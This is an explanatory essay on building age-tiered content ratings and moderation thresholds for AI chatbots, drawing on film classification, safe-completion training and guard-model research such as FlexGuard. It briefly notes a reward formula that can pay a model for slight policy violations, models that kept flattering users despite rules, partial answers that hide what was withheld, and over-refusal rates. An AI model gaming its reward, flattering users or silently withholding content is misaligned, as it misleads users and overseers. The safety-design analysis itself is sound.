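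Laws written for films are hard to apply to a tool that makes new pictures on demand. Under New Zealand's Films, Videos, and Publications Classification Act 1993, the Classification Office can ban a publication as "objectionable", restrict it to a certain age or group, or leave it unrestricted. A publication is a specific piece of existing content. The Office can classify a picture made with Grok, and it regularly classifies AI-generated material, but the Act gives no one the power to ban a website or a piece of software.

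New Zealand's 1993 classification Act can restrict publications but not the tools that make them. This limit made sense when banning a film took it out of circulation and there was no need for a power to ban cameras, but an image generator can replace a banned picture in seconds. New Zealand can still punish the user. Creating objectionable material carries heavy penalties, and a deepfake of a real person may break laws on harassment, defamation or harmful digital communications even if it isn't objectionable.

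A Minnesota law aims to curb apps and websites that create sexual images of people without their consent. xAI asked a federal court to block it, according to National Memo's *Musk Fighting To Protect AI Apps (Such As Grok)* (2026). The law doesn't need a film-style rating scale, because the offence is creating such images without consent.

Australia made online services responsible for applying its existing film classes. The Online Safety Act 2021 defines two classes of material by how the national Classification Board would treat it. Class 1 is material the Board would refuse to classify, such as child abuse images. Class 2 is material it would put in one of its two adults-only categories, X18+ for explicit sex and R18+ for other high-impact content.

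The definitions cover material the Board has never seen if the Board would be likely to give it one of those classifications. For material that isn't a film, a publication or a computer game, the test under the Act is how the Board would classify it using its approach to films. A film class can therefore apply to a chatbot's reply, which didn't exist until the user asked for it.

Industry associations then drafted codes on keeping children away from adults-only material, and the eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator, registered them. The codes that cover AI chatbots took effect on March 9, 2026. They require services to protect under-18s from pornography, high-impact violence and material that encourages suicide, self-harm or disordered eating. A service that offers pornography to adults must check users' ages first. Companies that break the rules risk penalties of up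 to A$49.5 million.

For chatbots, this is close to a two-tier system, with one limit for adults and another for everyone under 18. It makes little use of Australia's lower film ratings, such as PG and MA15+. Australia's R18+ is stricter than the American R, since a parent can't take a child to an R18+ film. *Deadpool* was rated R in the United States but only MA15+ in Australia, so "R-rated" chatbot content would mean something different in each country.

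An Australian provider has to predict the Board's decision. Its software may do this millions of times a day, and the Board will see almost none of the results. When a case is in doubt, the Commissioner can ask the Board for advice. Meta has no such arrangement for its 13+ standard because the MPA does not rate posts or chatbot replies.

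## Writing the tiers and the response for each

A developer that writes its own scale has to decide how many tiers it needs, which subjects to rate separately, and how to word the boundary between one tier and the next. It also has to decide what the model should do when a request falls above the user's tier, a choice a ratings board doesn't face because it can't rewrite a film.

### How many tiers

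With too few tiers, very different works share a rating, as they did under PG before 1984. But each extra tier adds a boundary for filmmakers to negotiate over.

A tier is useful in an AI product only if the model would answer differently in it and the product can identify which users belong there. If the product can only separate adults from under-18s, different tiers for ages 13 and 16 won't work unless a parent picks one. There should be roughly as many age tiers as audiences the product can distinguish, plus any stronger tier that adults can choose for themselves.

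The next choice is between one overall tier and a tier for each category of content. CARA's *Common Descriptor Elements* has separate criteria for violence, language, sex, nudity, drugs, smoking and theme, but a film receives only one rating. As a first approximation, the strongest category decides it. If *T*₁(*x*), *T*₂(*x*) and so on are the tiers of work *x* in each category, the overall tier is

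*T*(*x*) = max(*T*₁(*x*), *T*₂(*x*), …)

A film with PG language and R-level violence is therefore rated R. This is simple, but a parent who minds sex much more than violence can't set different limits for the two.

A chatbot could let users set a separate tier for each category, since it writes each answer on request. However, four categories with five tiers each would allow 625 (5⁴) combinations, far more than a developer could test properly. A developer could reasonably compromise by rating the categories separately inside the system and offering users a few presets, with the option of lowering one category. An adult recovering from an eating disorder could then lower the tier for that subject without restricting everything else to a child's level.

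Taking the maximum can also give too low a result, because categories interact. Under CARA's criteria, brief nudity and muted sexual content can each be PG-13, but nudity in a sexual scene generally means at least an R. A scale with separate categories needs a few rules for combinations, most obviously for sexual violence.

Film categories also leave gaps. CARA deals with self-harm under violence and theme, but a chatbot needs a separate category for it because the user may be the person at risk. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) introduced six written policies that developers can give to a content-classifying model as instructions. Two, on graphic violence and graphic sex, closely resemble film categories. The others cover harmful body ideals, dangerous challenges, romantic or violent roleplay, and age-restricted goods. OpenAI calls all six a starting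 point and encourages developers to adapt them.

### Counting words and judging context

CARA usually limits a PG-13 film to one harsh expletive, which is close to a counting rule. The descriptor "brief strong language" on a PG-13 film usually means a single use. Screenwriters know roughly what the rating allows, and anyone can check the result.

The BBFC has no such number and relies more on context, including who is swearing, how and why. In *The King's Speech* (2010), George VI swears in bursts as part of his speech therapy. CARA gave the film an R. The BBFC first gave it a 15, then lowered it to 12A, which admits younger children with an adult. The American distributor later muted some of the words to get a PG-13.

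An AI system can use both methods. Software can count words with almost no computation, and a language model can judge context, though less reliably. Counting suits the few rules where context seldom matters, but most depictions of violence and sex have to be judged in context.

But context rules are easier to exploit with a chatbot than with a film. A director has to build a whole film around a brutal scene to justify it, while a user only has to type "for a history lesson". The October 2025 Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) addresses this with a rule based on how the context shapes the answer. When a user asks for an example of extremist propaganda and an explanation of its harm, the model may quote a line if it labels the quotation and criticises it. Presenting the same line as a common slogan, without criticism, breaks the rule, and so does writing a recruitment pamphlet for ISIS, even with a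 disclaimer in front.

AI developers should copy CARA's rule that no film can receive more than a PG-13 for its subject alone. Only the way a film depicts its subject can raise the rating to R. Under a similar rule, a chatbot would give a fourteen-year-old a real answer about genocide or abortion, and the tier would limit only how graphic the answer is. In many over-refusals, the chatbot refuses because of the subject alone.

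### Descriptors and warnings

Descriptors let parents distinguish between films with the same rating, such as one rated R for "gore" and one rated R for "language". Some of CARA's distinctions are too fine to be much use. Few parents are likely to know that "strong bloody violence" means much of the violence is both strong and bloody, while "strong/bloody violence", with a slash, is less severe.

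A chatbot could put a descriptor such as "contains detailed injuries" before an answer. It could also label a toned-down answer with one such as "leaves out the operation itself; adults can change this in settings". The user then knows that something is missing and whether anyone could get it.

Language models already attach warnings without a rating system. For *Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books*, Yu, Knox and Wang (2026) questioned six models on 400 books. Half came from the American Library Association's records of books that people had tried to restrict or remove from schools and libraries. The other half were books of similar genre and period with no such record. They collected 40,800 answers in February 2026, using 17 prompts per book.

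The models refused only 30 times, or 0.07% of the time. They used cautionary language such as "mature content" in 44.6% of answers about the challenged books and 33.3% of answers about the others. The gap ranged from 8.4 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 15.3 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Yu and colleagues interpret this as a shift from refusing to warning. The finding suggests that models can discuss a controversial book with a parent or teacher without refusing. But the prompts asked the models to talk about books, not to write similar scenes, so the refusal rate for creative requests could be much higher.

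The warnings would also make poor descriptors, since a third of the answers about unchallenged books had one. They depended heavily on the prompt's wording too. The gap between the two groups was 19 points when the prompt asked for a library catalogue note on why the book had been challenged, but it disappeared when the prompt asked for the most controversial or explicit scenes. Some of this may come from the method, which found warnings by searching for keywords, so an answer explaining that parents had objected to "explicit" passages could count as a warning.

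The researchers estimate that only about 65% of the challenged books contain sexual content, but 87.5% of answers about those books mentioned it. For the other books, the estimate was about 5% and 44.5% of answers mentioned sexual content, though some may have done so only to say there was none. CARA's raters write a descriptor after watching the film, whereas a model may be relying on the book's reputation, learned from news stories and library disputes.

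### Changing the answer instead of blocking it

A distributor that wants a lighter rating has to recut the film, but a chatbot can write a different version straight away. The table lists the main options. Most of the examples come from OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) is the source of the one about car thieves, and the massacre example is invented.

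| Response | What the user gets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Full answer | Everything requested | A factual account of what happens during sex |
| Warning | Everything, after a note on what it contains | A history of a massacre that opens with a content note |
| Less explicit version | The same work with a milder depiction | A steamy story set on a train, without the explicit details |
| Safe completion | General information without usable instructions | A broad overview of how car thieves operate |
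| Redirection | Something related | An explanation of how ISIS pamphlets recruit people, in place of a pamphlet |
| Refusal | Nothing | No help with growing a dangerous virus |

A less explicit version works when the risk is exposure harm, because a milder scene does less harm to the reader. It does not reduce misuse harm, since bomb instructions are just as dangerous without graphic description. Requests that risk misuse need a safe completion or a refusal.

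Developers used to train models mainly to sort requests into ones to answer and ones to refuse. Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI illustrate the weakness of this approach with two prompts that ask for the same electrical details about setting off a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. OpenAI's o3, which had refusal training, answered in full when the request read like an engineering problem but refused when it began "Tell me how to light a pyrogen at a distance". GPT-5, which had safe-completion training, withheld the details even for the engineering version and suggested safety standards and manufacturers' data instead.

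Safe-completion training has two stages. In the first, a model reads the written policy along with each request and chooses a full answer, a safe completion, or a refusal with a reason and alternatives. A second model discards unsafe answers. OpenAI then trains on the rest without the policy in the request, so the model learns to apply it from memory.

The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out answers and receives a score for each. The score is

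*r* = *h* × *s*

where *h* is helpfulness and *s* is safety, both between 0 and 1. To take some made-up numbers, a complete bomb recipe might have *h* = 1 and *s* = 0, so it earns nothing. A bare refusal is perfectly safe but almost useless, so with *h* = 0.1 it earns 0.1. A safe general explanation with *h* = 0.6 earns 0.6. Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as a clear reason for refusing or a useful alternative.

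Multiplying the two scores can reward the model for breaking the policy slightly. An answer that does so, with *s* = 0.8 and *h* = 0.9, earns 0.72, more than the safe explanation. In one controlled test, the safe-completion model did slightly worse than the refusal-trained one on malicious requests about illegal activity. Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were probably minor, which is the kind the formula would encourage, but the test doesn't establish the cause.

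Overall, the results favour safe completions. The researchers compared two experimental models that differed only in their safety training, and o3 with GPT-5, which differ in many other ways. For 2,000 ChatGPT requests related to illegal behaviour, three to five people judged each pair of answers without seeing OpenAI's policy.

| Model | Answers judged safe | Answers judged more helpful than the other model's |
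|---|---|---|
| Experimental, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Experimental, safe-completion training | 90% | 53% |
| o3, refusal training | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5, safe-completion training | 90% | 56% |

The experimental pair is the better evidence, and it shows a large gain in helpfulness with no loss of safety. GPT-5's failures were also milder than o3's. On 620 prompts about biological risks, an automated grader rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

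The policy still takes intent into account. If a user writes "I want to blow up this building", the model should refuse even general information that it would give to someone else.

Yuan and colleagues used a policy for each category of content, but not for each audience. A developer could adapt the method to tiers by scoring *s* against the policy for the user's tier. The same gory scene would then score high for an adult and low for a child. Developers can also improve the refusals themselves. *ALTSTEER* (2026) keeps the decision to refuse but steers the model towards explaining it and offering alternatives.

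### How people react to partial answers

*Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 480 people in the United States each rated eight chatbot replies. For each request, the participant had to imagine a harmless or malicious motive. For example, someone asking for classic jokes might be compiling a coffee-table book or looking for jokes to turn against a group. Each reply was a full answer, a bare refusal, a refusal with a reason, a redirection, or "partial compliance", which gave general information without usable details.

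Participants liked full answers best, even when they imagined a malicious motive. Partial compliance came next, lowering ratings such as helpfulness and satisfaction by less than half as much as a bare refusal did. A refusal with a reason did slightly better than a redirection. The imagined motive affected the ratings far less than whether the reply matched what participants expected.

Zheng and colleagues also tested nine language models, none of them GPT-5, and found that they seldom used partial compliance. Reward models, which score answers during training, often ranked it last. This may explain why it was rare, and it fits OpenAI's decision to reward partial answers directly.

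The experiment is limited because participants read only single replies written in advance, and nobody could check whether they kept the assigned motive in mind. A bigger problem is that the researchers defined partial compliance as a deliberately vague reply with no mention that anything was withheld. People may have liked these replies partly because they didn't notice that the chatbot had turned them down.

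A developer shouldn't copy that part. Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, presenting a watered-down answer as a full one is a form of dishonesty. Television channels often say at the start when they have cut a film for broadcast. The experiment didn't include a partial answer with a similar notice, so it's unclear how much of the advantage would remain if one were added.

### OpenAI's tier for teenagers

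OpenAI's Under-18 Principles, which it added to the Model Spec in December 2025, are a working example of a single tier. They cover users aged 13 to 17 and begin with four commitments. The model should put teenagers' safety first even when this conflicts with other goals, encourage offline relationships and trusted sources of help, treat teenagers neither as small children nor as adults, and set clear expectations. OpenAI also lists areas that need extra care, including self-harm, sexualised roleplay, graphic content, dangerous activities, disordered eating and requests to keep unsafe behaviour secret.

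The detailed rules are stricter than a PG-13 rating. According to *OpenAI tightens AI rules for teens but concerns remain* (Knutsson, 2025), the model must avoid immersive romantic roleplay with teenagers, and violent or sexual roleplay even when it isn't graphic. It should also avoid helping teenagers hide risky behaviour from their parents. These limits apply even if the user calls the request fictional, historical or educational.

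The tier for teenagers includes things the model should add, while a film tier only limits what a work contains. If a teenager seems to be in trouble, the model should encourage them to talk to someone they trust, and in an emergency urge them to contact emergency services. The tier also restricts roleplay, because the teenager takes part in the story instead of just reading it.

The rule ignores fictional framing, which makes it hard to get around but also blunt. Read literally, it could stop a sixteen-year-old from rehearsing the final fight in *Macbeth* with a chatbot. It also sets the same limits for a thirteen-year-old and a seventeen-year-old, as Instagram does.

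Critics quoted by Knutsson want evidence that the model follows the rules in real conversations. They point out that earlier versions of the Model Spec banned excessive agreeableness, but the models kept mirroring users.

### One scene at four tiers

Suppose a user asks for a scene in which a field surgeon amputates a soldier's leg. A developer could write four tiers for the scene by adapting CARA's violence criteria for PG, PG-13, R and NC-17.

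| Tier | Rule | What the model writes |
|---|---|---|
| Under 13 | Injury and pain may happen out of sight. No blood, visible wounds or deaths. | The soldier's friend waits outside the tent and hears him cry out. Later the soldier wakes up, learns that he has lost the leg and asks for water. |
| 13 to 17 | Some blood and strong fear, but no lingering detail of a wound. | The surgeon picks up a saw while two orderlies hold the soldier down. The narration stays on the soldier's face until the operation is over. |
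| Adult | Graphic injuries where the story calls for them, but not at length for their own sake. | The scene shows the cut, the saw reaching bone and the surgeon tying off the arteries, then returns to the characters. |
| Adult with graphic content turned on | No limit on injury detail. Rules on other kinds of harm still apply. | The scene follows the whole operation closely, including the infected tissue and a second cut after the first goes wrong. |

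The youngest tier can include the subject because the rule is about how it is depicted. In *Gone with the Wind*, which is rated G, an army surgeon amputates a soldier's leg off camera while the man screams.

CARA's descriptor "bloody images" would fit the teenage version. The adult version would need "grisly images", which CARA uses only for films rated R. In the two younger tiers, the model should add a line saying it kept the operation out of view, so the user doesn't mistake the gap for bad writing.

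The line between the two adult tiers is the least certain. The October 2025 Model Spec allowed extreme gore in artistic and historical contexts, and a war story arguably qualifies, so an adult might have received the fourth version without changing a setting. A separate setting mostly protects adults who want a war story but don't expect several pages of surgery.

A follow-up request can fall under a different rule from the original question. A thirteen-year-old who asks why Civil War surgeons amputated so often should get a direct answer about shattered bone and infection. If the same user then asks to play the surgeon in a roleplay, the developer has to decide whether surgery counts as violent roleplay. Allowing it with the teenage limit on gore would be sensible, since the surgeon is trying to save the patient.

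An adult with graphic content turned on might ask how much morphine would kill the soldier. The gore setting doesn't apply to that question, which belongs under self-harm and misuse. The model can write that the surgeon gave him too much without naming a dose.

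## Setting the thresholds between tiers

A system often can't determine with certainty whether an answer fits a tier's description of allowed content, so the developer needs a rule for doubtful cases. The rule should depend on the audience, because a mistake that hardly affects an adult can matter much more to a thirteen-year-old.

### The cost of each mistake

The system can refuse an answer that would have suited the user, or give one that doesn't. Let C_over be the cost of a wrong refusal, C_under the cost of a wrong answer, and *p* the chance that the answer is unsuitable for this audience. Answering has an expected cost of *p* × C_under, and refusing has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C_over. Answering is cheaper when

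*p* × C_under < (1 − *p*) × C_over

which rearranges to

*p* < C_over / (C_over + C_under)

Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001) gives the general form of this rule for any classifier that chooses between two labels. The costs can be in any unit, since only their ratio affects the result.

For an adult, a developer might treat a wrong answer and a wrong refusal as equally bad. The cut-off is then 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5, so the system answers whenever the answer is more likely to be suitable than not. For a teenager, the developer might treat a wrong answer as nine times as bad as a wrong refusal. The cut-off then falls to 1 / (1 + 9) = 0.1, so the system answers only when the chance that the answer is unsuitable is below 10%.

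Suppose, for simplicity, that a battle scene has the same one in five chance of being unsuitable for the adult as for the teenager. The adult gets the scene and the teenager doesn't, although it would probably have been fine. Over 100 such requests from teenagers, refusing them all blocks 80 suitable scenes, a loss of 80 × 1 = 80, while answering them all shows 20 unsuitable ones, a loss of 20 × 9 = 180. Some over-refusal of teenagers is therefore a deliberate result of the rule. Elkan gives a similar example from banking, where it can be rational to decline a large card payment that is most likely legitimate. In practice *p* would also be higher for the teenager, so the audience affects both sides of the inequality.

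Nobody can measure whether a wrong answer is nine times as bad as a wrong refusal, but a developer could ask parents how many harmless stories they would give up to block one unsuitable story. CARA's voting rules imply a rough ratio of this kind. If the share of raters who object stands in for *p*, a simple majority vote has a cut-off of about one half. The two-thirds vote that allows a second harsh expletive in a PG-13 film has a cut-off of one third, so a wrong PG-13 counts as twice as bad as a wrong R.

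The rule also explains why the worst requests need a fixed limit. If a wrong answer is a million times as bad as a wrong refusal, the system should answer only when *p* is below about one in a million, and no classifier can estimate chances that small. For ordinary requests, the main complication is that the system may be unsure of the user's age, and therefore of how bad each kind of error would be.

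A chatbot can also give a partial, milder answer. *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* (2025) adds human review at a fixed cost as a third choice and shows that one cut-off becomes two. Human review is too slow for most conversations, but a partial answer could take its place.

Let *p* be the probability that the full answer is unsuitable. Suppose an unsuitable full answer has a loss of 9 for the teenager and 1 for the adult, a wrong refusal has a loss of 1, and the milder version has a loss of 0.3 whether or not the full answer was suitable. To minimize expected loss, the system gives the teenager the full answer when *p* is below 0.3 / 9, or about 0.03, and gives it to the adult when *p* is below 0.3. It refuses both when *p* is above 0.7 and gives the milder version in between. In this example, the user's age changes the threshold for toning a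 story down but not the threshold for refusing.

### Severity and probability

The cost rule requires a probability, but many moderation systems produce a severity score, and a score of 80 out of 100 doesn't mean an 80% probability. A scene that clearly contains only a mild punch has low severity and little uncertainty. The question "how do I kill it" is uncertain, and could be harmless or very serious depending on whether "it" refers to a frozen program or a person.

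Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *ProbGuard*, trained a filter to estimate the probability that a model's answer will turn out unsafe, given its opening words. They had the model finish each opening 16 times and measured the share of endings that a judge model called unsafe. Four unsafe endings out of 16 give a probability of 0.25 whether those endings are slightly rude or contain bomb recipes, so a developer would still need to know how severe they are.

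To use the cost rule with a severity score, the developer has to convert the score into a probability that the answer is unsuitable. It could ask parents and other adults to judge a sample of answers for each audience, then calculate how often answers at each score were judged unsuitable. The figures below are invented.

| Severity score | Unsuitable for adults | Unsuitable for ages 13 to 17 |
|---|---|---|
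| 0–20 | 0% | 1% |
| 21–40 | 2% | 8% |
| 41–60 | 15% | 45% |
| 61–80 | 40% | 85% |
| 81–100 | 80% | 99% |

With cut-offs of 0.5 and 0.1, the threshold *t*(*a*) would be about 80 for adults and about 40 for teenagers. The system compares an answer's score with this threshold.

If the system estimates *p* directly, the estimates need to be calibrated, meaning that about one in ten answers given a probability of 0.1 is unsuitable. Calibration matters most when a developer wants to move the cut-off. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) makes this point about medical classifiers, and adds that with a single fixed cut-off, the system only needs to put cases on the correct side. When scores rank cases well but are poor estimates of probability, Elkan recommends finding the threshold by experiment.

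Guard models, the filters that check requests and answers, are often poorly calibrated. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) found that the average gap between predicted probability and observed frequency was 0.138 for Qwen3Guard, a widely used guard model, and 0.088 for their own. Qwen3Guard's average gap is larger than the teenager's cut-off of 0.1. The gap could be smaller at low probabilities, but a developer would have to check that before relying on such a strict cut-off.

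Even a well-calibrated model can mislead if it learned from an unrealistic mix of examples. Lek and colleagues trained theirs on equal numbers of safe and unsafe items, whereas most requests to a chatbot are harmless. Elkan derived a correction, which is simplest in terms of odds, *p* / (1 − *p*). If *b* is the unsafe share in training and *b*′ the share in the product, then

new odds = old odds × [*b*′ / (1 − *b*′)] ÷ [*b* / (1 − *b*)]

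Suppose half the training items are unsafe but only 2% of the product's answers are. Correcting for this difference lowers a predicted 0.9 probability that an answer is unsafe to about 0.16. An adult should get that answer under a 0.5 cut-off, but a system that skipped the correction would refuse it. The correction assumes that safe items are of the same kinds in training and in the product, and likewise unsafe items, which is rarely exactly true.

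### FlexBench's five levels

*FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, February 2026) introduced FlexBench, a test of whether moderation systems still work when the threshold moves. FlexBench has 2,000 user requests and 2,000 request-and-answer pairs, all in English. Each item has one of five severity levels, and the line between safe and unsafe differs across three strictness settings.

| Level | Score | Typical request | Suggested response | Safe under |
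|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 0–20 | No risky content, or abstract discussion | Answer | Strict, moderate and loose |
| Low | 21–40 | A mild mention with no direction to act | Answer | Moderate and loose |
| Moderate | 41–60 | Probing questions with vague intent | Answer with a warning | Loose |
| High | 61–80 | Specific steps, with clearer intent | Refuse and offer an alternative | None |
| Extreme | 81–100 | A complete guide or an explicit breach of policy | Refuse | None |

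An AI model drafted the labels, and five professional annotators checked and corrected them. The annotators then reviewed a different part of the data, and a senior annotator settled disagreements. Working from drafts raised the annotators' speed from about 25 items an hour to 90, but seeing the drafts first may also have pulled their labels towards the AI's.

The scale covers violence, illegal activity, sexual content, privacy, hate, misinformation and attempts to get around a model's rules. A teenage tier would also need separate categories for self-harm and eating disorders, which the scale doesn't have.

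The scale also mixes content that should have different rules. Its top level for sexual requests includes both pornography and sexual content involving minors. A developer that raised the threshold far enough to allow pornography for adults would also allow sexual content involving minors. Prohibited content needs a separate check that applies wherever the threshold is set.

### How FlexGuard learns to score

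Ding and colleagues built a moderation model, FlexGuard, to go with the test. FlexGuard gives each item a category and a score from 0 to 100, and the developer chooses the threshold. Most public training data is labeled only "safe" or "unsafe", so the researchers first had to produce scores.

An AI judge, Doubao-1.6-Pro, applies written criteria for each category. It starts from a base score for the level and adds or subtracts points for features such as clear intent or vague wording. In one example, FlexGuard scored an answer describing torture techniques in a similar way. It started from 80 for detailed violent methods, then added 8 for their concentration, 3 for the number of risk factors and 3 because violence filled more than half the answer, for a total of 94. Experts chose these points, so the total is a severity score, not a probability.

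The researchers then compressed the judge's scores to fit the original labels. Items labelled safe received scores from 0 to 40, and items labelled unsafe received scores from 40 to 100. A raw score of 50 became 20 for a safe item and 70 for an unsafe one. This step, which they call calibration, only makes the scores consistent with the labels, so the line at 40 partly reflects the policies of whoever labelled the original datasets.

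An eight-billion-parameter language model first learns to imitate the judge's reasoning, categories and scores. It is then trained with reinforcement learning, gaining or losing one point depending on whether its category is correct, and up to two points depending on how close its score is to the target.

Most of the improvement came from the graded targets. On requests, a version trained only on safe and unsafe labels had an average F1 of 64.3 across the three settings (F1 combines precision and recall, and 100 is the best score). Training on the adjusted scores raised the average to 77.9, and the second stage raised it to 81.8. When the second stage rewarded only the category, the average was 69.7.

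Ding and colleagues tried two ways of setting thresholds. Rubric thresholds come straight from the scale, at 20 for strict, 40 for moderate and 60 for loose. Calibrated thresholds come from trying every cut-off on a small labelled validation set and keeping the one with the highest F1 score.

F1 counts wrong refusals and wrong answers alike, so a developer that cares more about wrong answers shouldn't copy the second method exactly. It could instead choose the threshold that minimizes C_over × wrong refusals + C_under × wrong answers. For teenagers, with C_over = 1 and C_under = 9, this would usually give a lower threshold than F1 does. The validation set would also need a realistic share of unsuitable answers.

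### Results at three settings

The table gives F1 scores for FlexGuard and four other systems. Doubao-1.8 and GPT-5 are general models that received written criteria for each setting. Qwen3Guard and BingoGuard are guard models whose cut-offs the researchers tuned for each setting.

| System | Requests: strict | Moderate | Loose | Answers: strict | Moderate | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlexGuard, calibrated thresholds | 84.0 | 83.1 | 78.3 | 75.8 | 82.7 | 82.4 |
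| FlexGuard, rubric thresholds | 80.6 | 83.6 | 76.6 | 75.8 | 83.2 | 77.0 |
| Doubao-1.8 | 78.1 | 79.9 | 73.8 | 73.5 | 81.2 | 73.7 |
| GPT-5 | 71.0 | 77.6 | 71.3 | 74.1 | 81.3 | 76.9 |
| Qwen3Guard | 83.0 | 75.2 | 67.1 | 69.2 | 81.2 | 79.5 |
| BingoGuard | 81.8 | 72.5 | 68.3 | 74.8 | 78.4 | 76.6 |

With calibrated thresholds, FlexGuard has the best average on both halves of the test. It averages 81.8 on requests, compared with 77.3 for Doubao-1.8, and 80.3 on answers, compared with 77.4 for GPT-5. The gain on answers is about 3.7% in relative terms, although Ding and colleagues report it as 9.64% in their discussion.

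The paper emphasises how much the other systems vary between settings. Qwen3Guard's F1 score on requests drops from 83.0 to 67.1, about 16 points or 19.2% in relative terms. But part of this drop comes from the test's design. Half of the items are unsafe under the strict setting, 37.5% under the moderate one and 25% under the loose one. F1 tends to fall when unsafe items become rarer, even if the system is just as good at recognising them.

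A filter that catches 80% of unsafe items and wrongly flags 15% of safe ones under every setting would have an F1 of 82 under the strict setting and 71 under the loose one. A filter that flagged everything would score 66.7, 54.5 and 40.0 from strict to loose. Two older guard models, LlamaGuard3 and WildGuard, score exactly 66.67 on some of the strict tests, which suggests that their tuned cut-offs flagged every item.

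Comparisons between systems at the same setting are more reliable. On requests, FlexGuard with calibrated thresholds leads Qwen3Guard by one point under the strict setting and by 11 under the loose one. This supports the case for graded scores, since training a model on a single line between safe and unsafe does little to teach it the differences among items on the same side. On other public tests, which have only one line, FlexGuard's advantage mostly disappears. It narrowly leads BingoGuard on answers but falls slightly behind it on requests.

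### How far the scores can be trusted

FlexGuard can't be much more accurate than the scores it learned from. Ding and colleagues had people label 1,000 training items from scratch and compared the results with those of three AI judges. Doubao-1.6-Pro agreed with the people on 69.9% of requests and 63.2% of answers. Fitting the scores to the original labels raised these figures to 72.1% and 65.1%. The other two judges, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5, agreed with the people on only 51% to 56% of items before that step. These percentages are not corrected for chance agreement.

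Even the best judge differed from the human annotators on more than a quarter of requests and about a third of answers. It was much better at ranking them by severity, with a rank correlation between its scores and the human severity levels of 0.83 for requests and 0.81 for answers, where 1 is a perfect match. The judge can usually tell a mild scene from an extreme one, but it is less reliable near the boundary between two levels.

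A difference between scores of 38 and 42 therefore means little, even though a threshold of 40 separates them. When an answer scores within a few points of the threshold, a developer could give a milder version of it or run a slower check. The developer should also be wary of offering more tiers than the scores can reliably separate. Five may be too many if the judge and the annotators disagree this often about where one tier ends.

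The agreement figures also compare the judge only with annotators trained on the same criteria, so they don't show whether the lines fall where parents would put them, which is the standard CARA tries to meet.

### Giving the model a written policy

A developer can give the model a different written policy for each audience when it handles a request, instead of moving a threshold. *Controllable Safety Alignment* (Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, 2024) provided an early method for this. One of its policies, for a game company, allows blood and dead bodies but not severed limbs. Another, for a publisher in Arab and Islamic regions, disallows alcohol. When a user under that policy asked for a story about someone opening a bar, the model wrote about a character who served juice, coffee and tea.

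Zhang and colleagues trained the model on many combinations of policies and requests. They gave possible answers a small penalty for each allowed kind of risk they contained, a medium penalty for failing to answer, and a large penalty for each disallowed kind of risk. Training builds the ratio between these penalties into the model, so a new policy can change what the model treats as disallowed, but not how heavily training weighed a wrong refusal against a wrong answer.

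On the kinds of policies it had seen in training, a Llama model trained this way gave helpful answers that followed the policy 52.0% of the time, compared with 28.6% for the same model given five worked examples instead of the training. The share of helpful answers that broke the policy was also higher for the trained model, at 5.2% compared with 1.8%. On unfamiliar policies, the trained model did worse on both measures, at 42.8% and 8.0%. The researchers proposed that the provider review each policy and that ordinary users never be able to edit it, since a teenager could otherwise write a more permissive one.

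OpenAI applied the idea to moderation with gpt-oss-safeguard, a model that reads a policy and labels content under it. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) describes a test that required the model to apply several policies at once and get every label right. The larger version succeeded 46.3% of the time, slightly ahead of GPT-5's 43.2%. Classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples could still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. It is also slow and expensive, so OpenAI first runs smaller classifiers to choose which content it should check.

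According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, the approach suits nuanced subjects, cases with few labelled examples, and uses where a good explanation matters more than speed. OpenAI wrote its six policies covering teenagers for use with gpt-oss-safeguard, and a developer can change them without collecting new scores or retraining a model.

Several groups have tried to reduce the delay. In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) compressed the model's reasoning about a policy into ten internal steps. Their system averaged 84.5% accuracy and ran about 11 times as fast as a comparable model that reasoned in words. *SingGuard* (2026) describes a model with a quick mode for easy cases and a slower one that checks each rule. Its training data includes the same content labeled differently under different policies. In *MOSAIC*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) replaced written instructions with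 learned codes that a developer can switch on for particular users or regions. But parents can't read a learned code to find out what it allows.

A more basic weakness of written policies is that stricter wording doesn't always produce stricter decisions. Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues (2026), in *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment*, found this when they had a language model write guidelines of increasing strictness. They kept a pair for training only if they were statistically confident that the stricter version would flag more than 95% of what the lenient one flagged. Even then, only 85 of 100 pairs checked by hand were in the intended order. Their finished model did well on the test policies from 2024, with an F1 of 94.6.

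With numerical thresholds, any answer that passes the teenage limit of 20 also passes the adult limit of 40, so the system can never give a teenager something it would refuse an adult. Separate written policies could allow this by accident.

Long policies cause further errors. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could list exactly which rules in a set a conversation had broken. GPT-5.5, the best model overall, got the whole list right in 54.0% of cases when the rules were independent, 35.3% when the policies had exceptions and conditions, and 12.9% when they also used invented concepts. The test is harder than deciding whether to answer, because a typical conversation broke about six rules and missing one counted as a failure. But some of the mistakes would matter in a chatbot, such as treating a quoted or rejected statement as if the speaker had endorsed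 it, or applying an exception because one phrase seemed to fit.

Smaller models did much better when they checked one rule at a time. When the rules included exceptions and conditions, the larger gpt-oss-safeguard got the full list right in 2.0% of cases after reading the whole policy, but in 42.3% when it checked each rule separately. FlexGuard got only 6.2% right even with separate checks. A developer can use its scores to change how much violence to allow, but the scores don't help it apply an unfamiliar set of rules.

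A developer can combine scores with written policies. Gore and strong language vary by degree, so a score with a threshold for each audience suits them. Rules about romantic roleplay or keeping secrets from parents depend on what is happening in the conversation, so short written policies suit them better. Before release, the developer should run the same sample of answers through every tier and look for any that the teenage policy allows but the adult policy refuses.

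## Finding out who is asking

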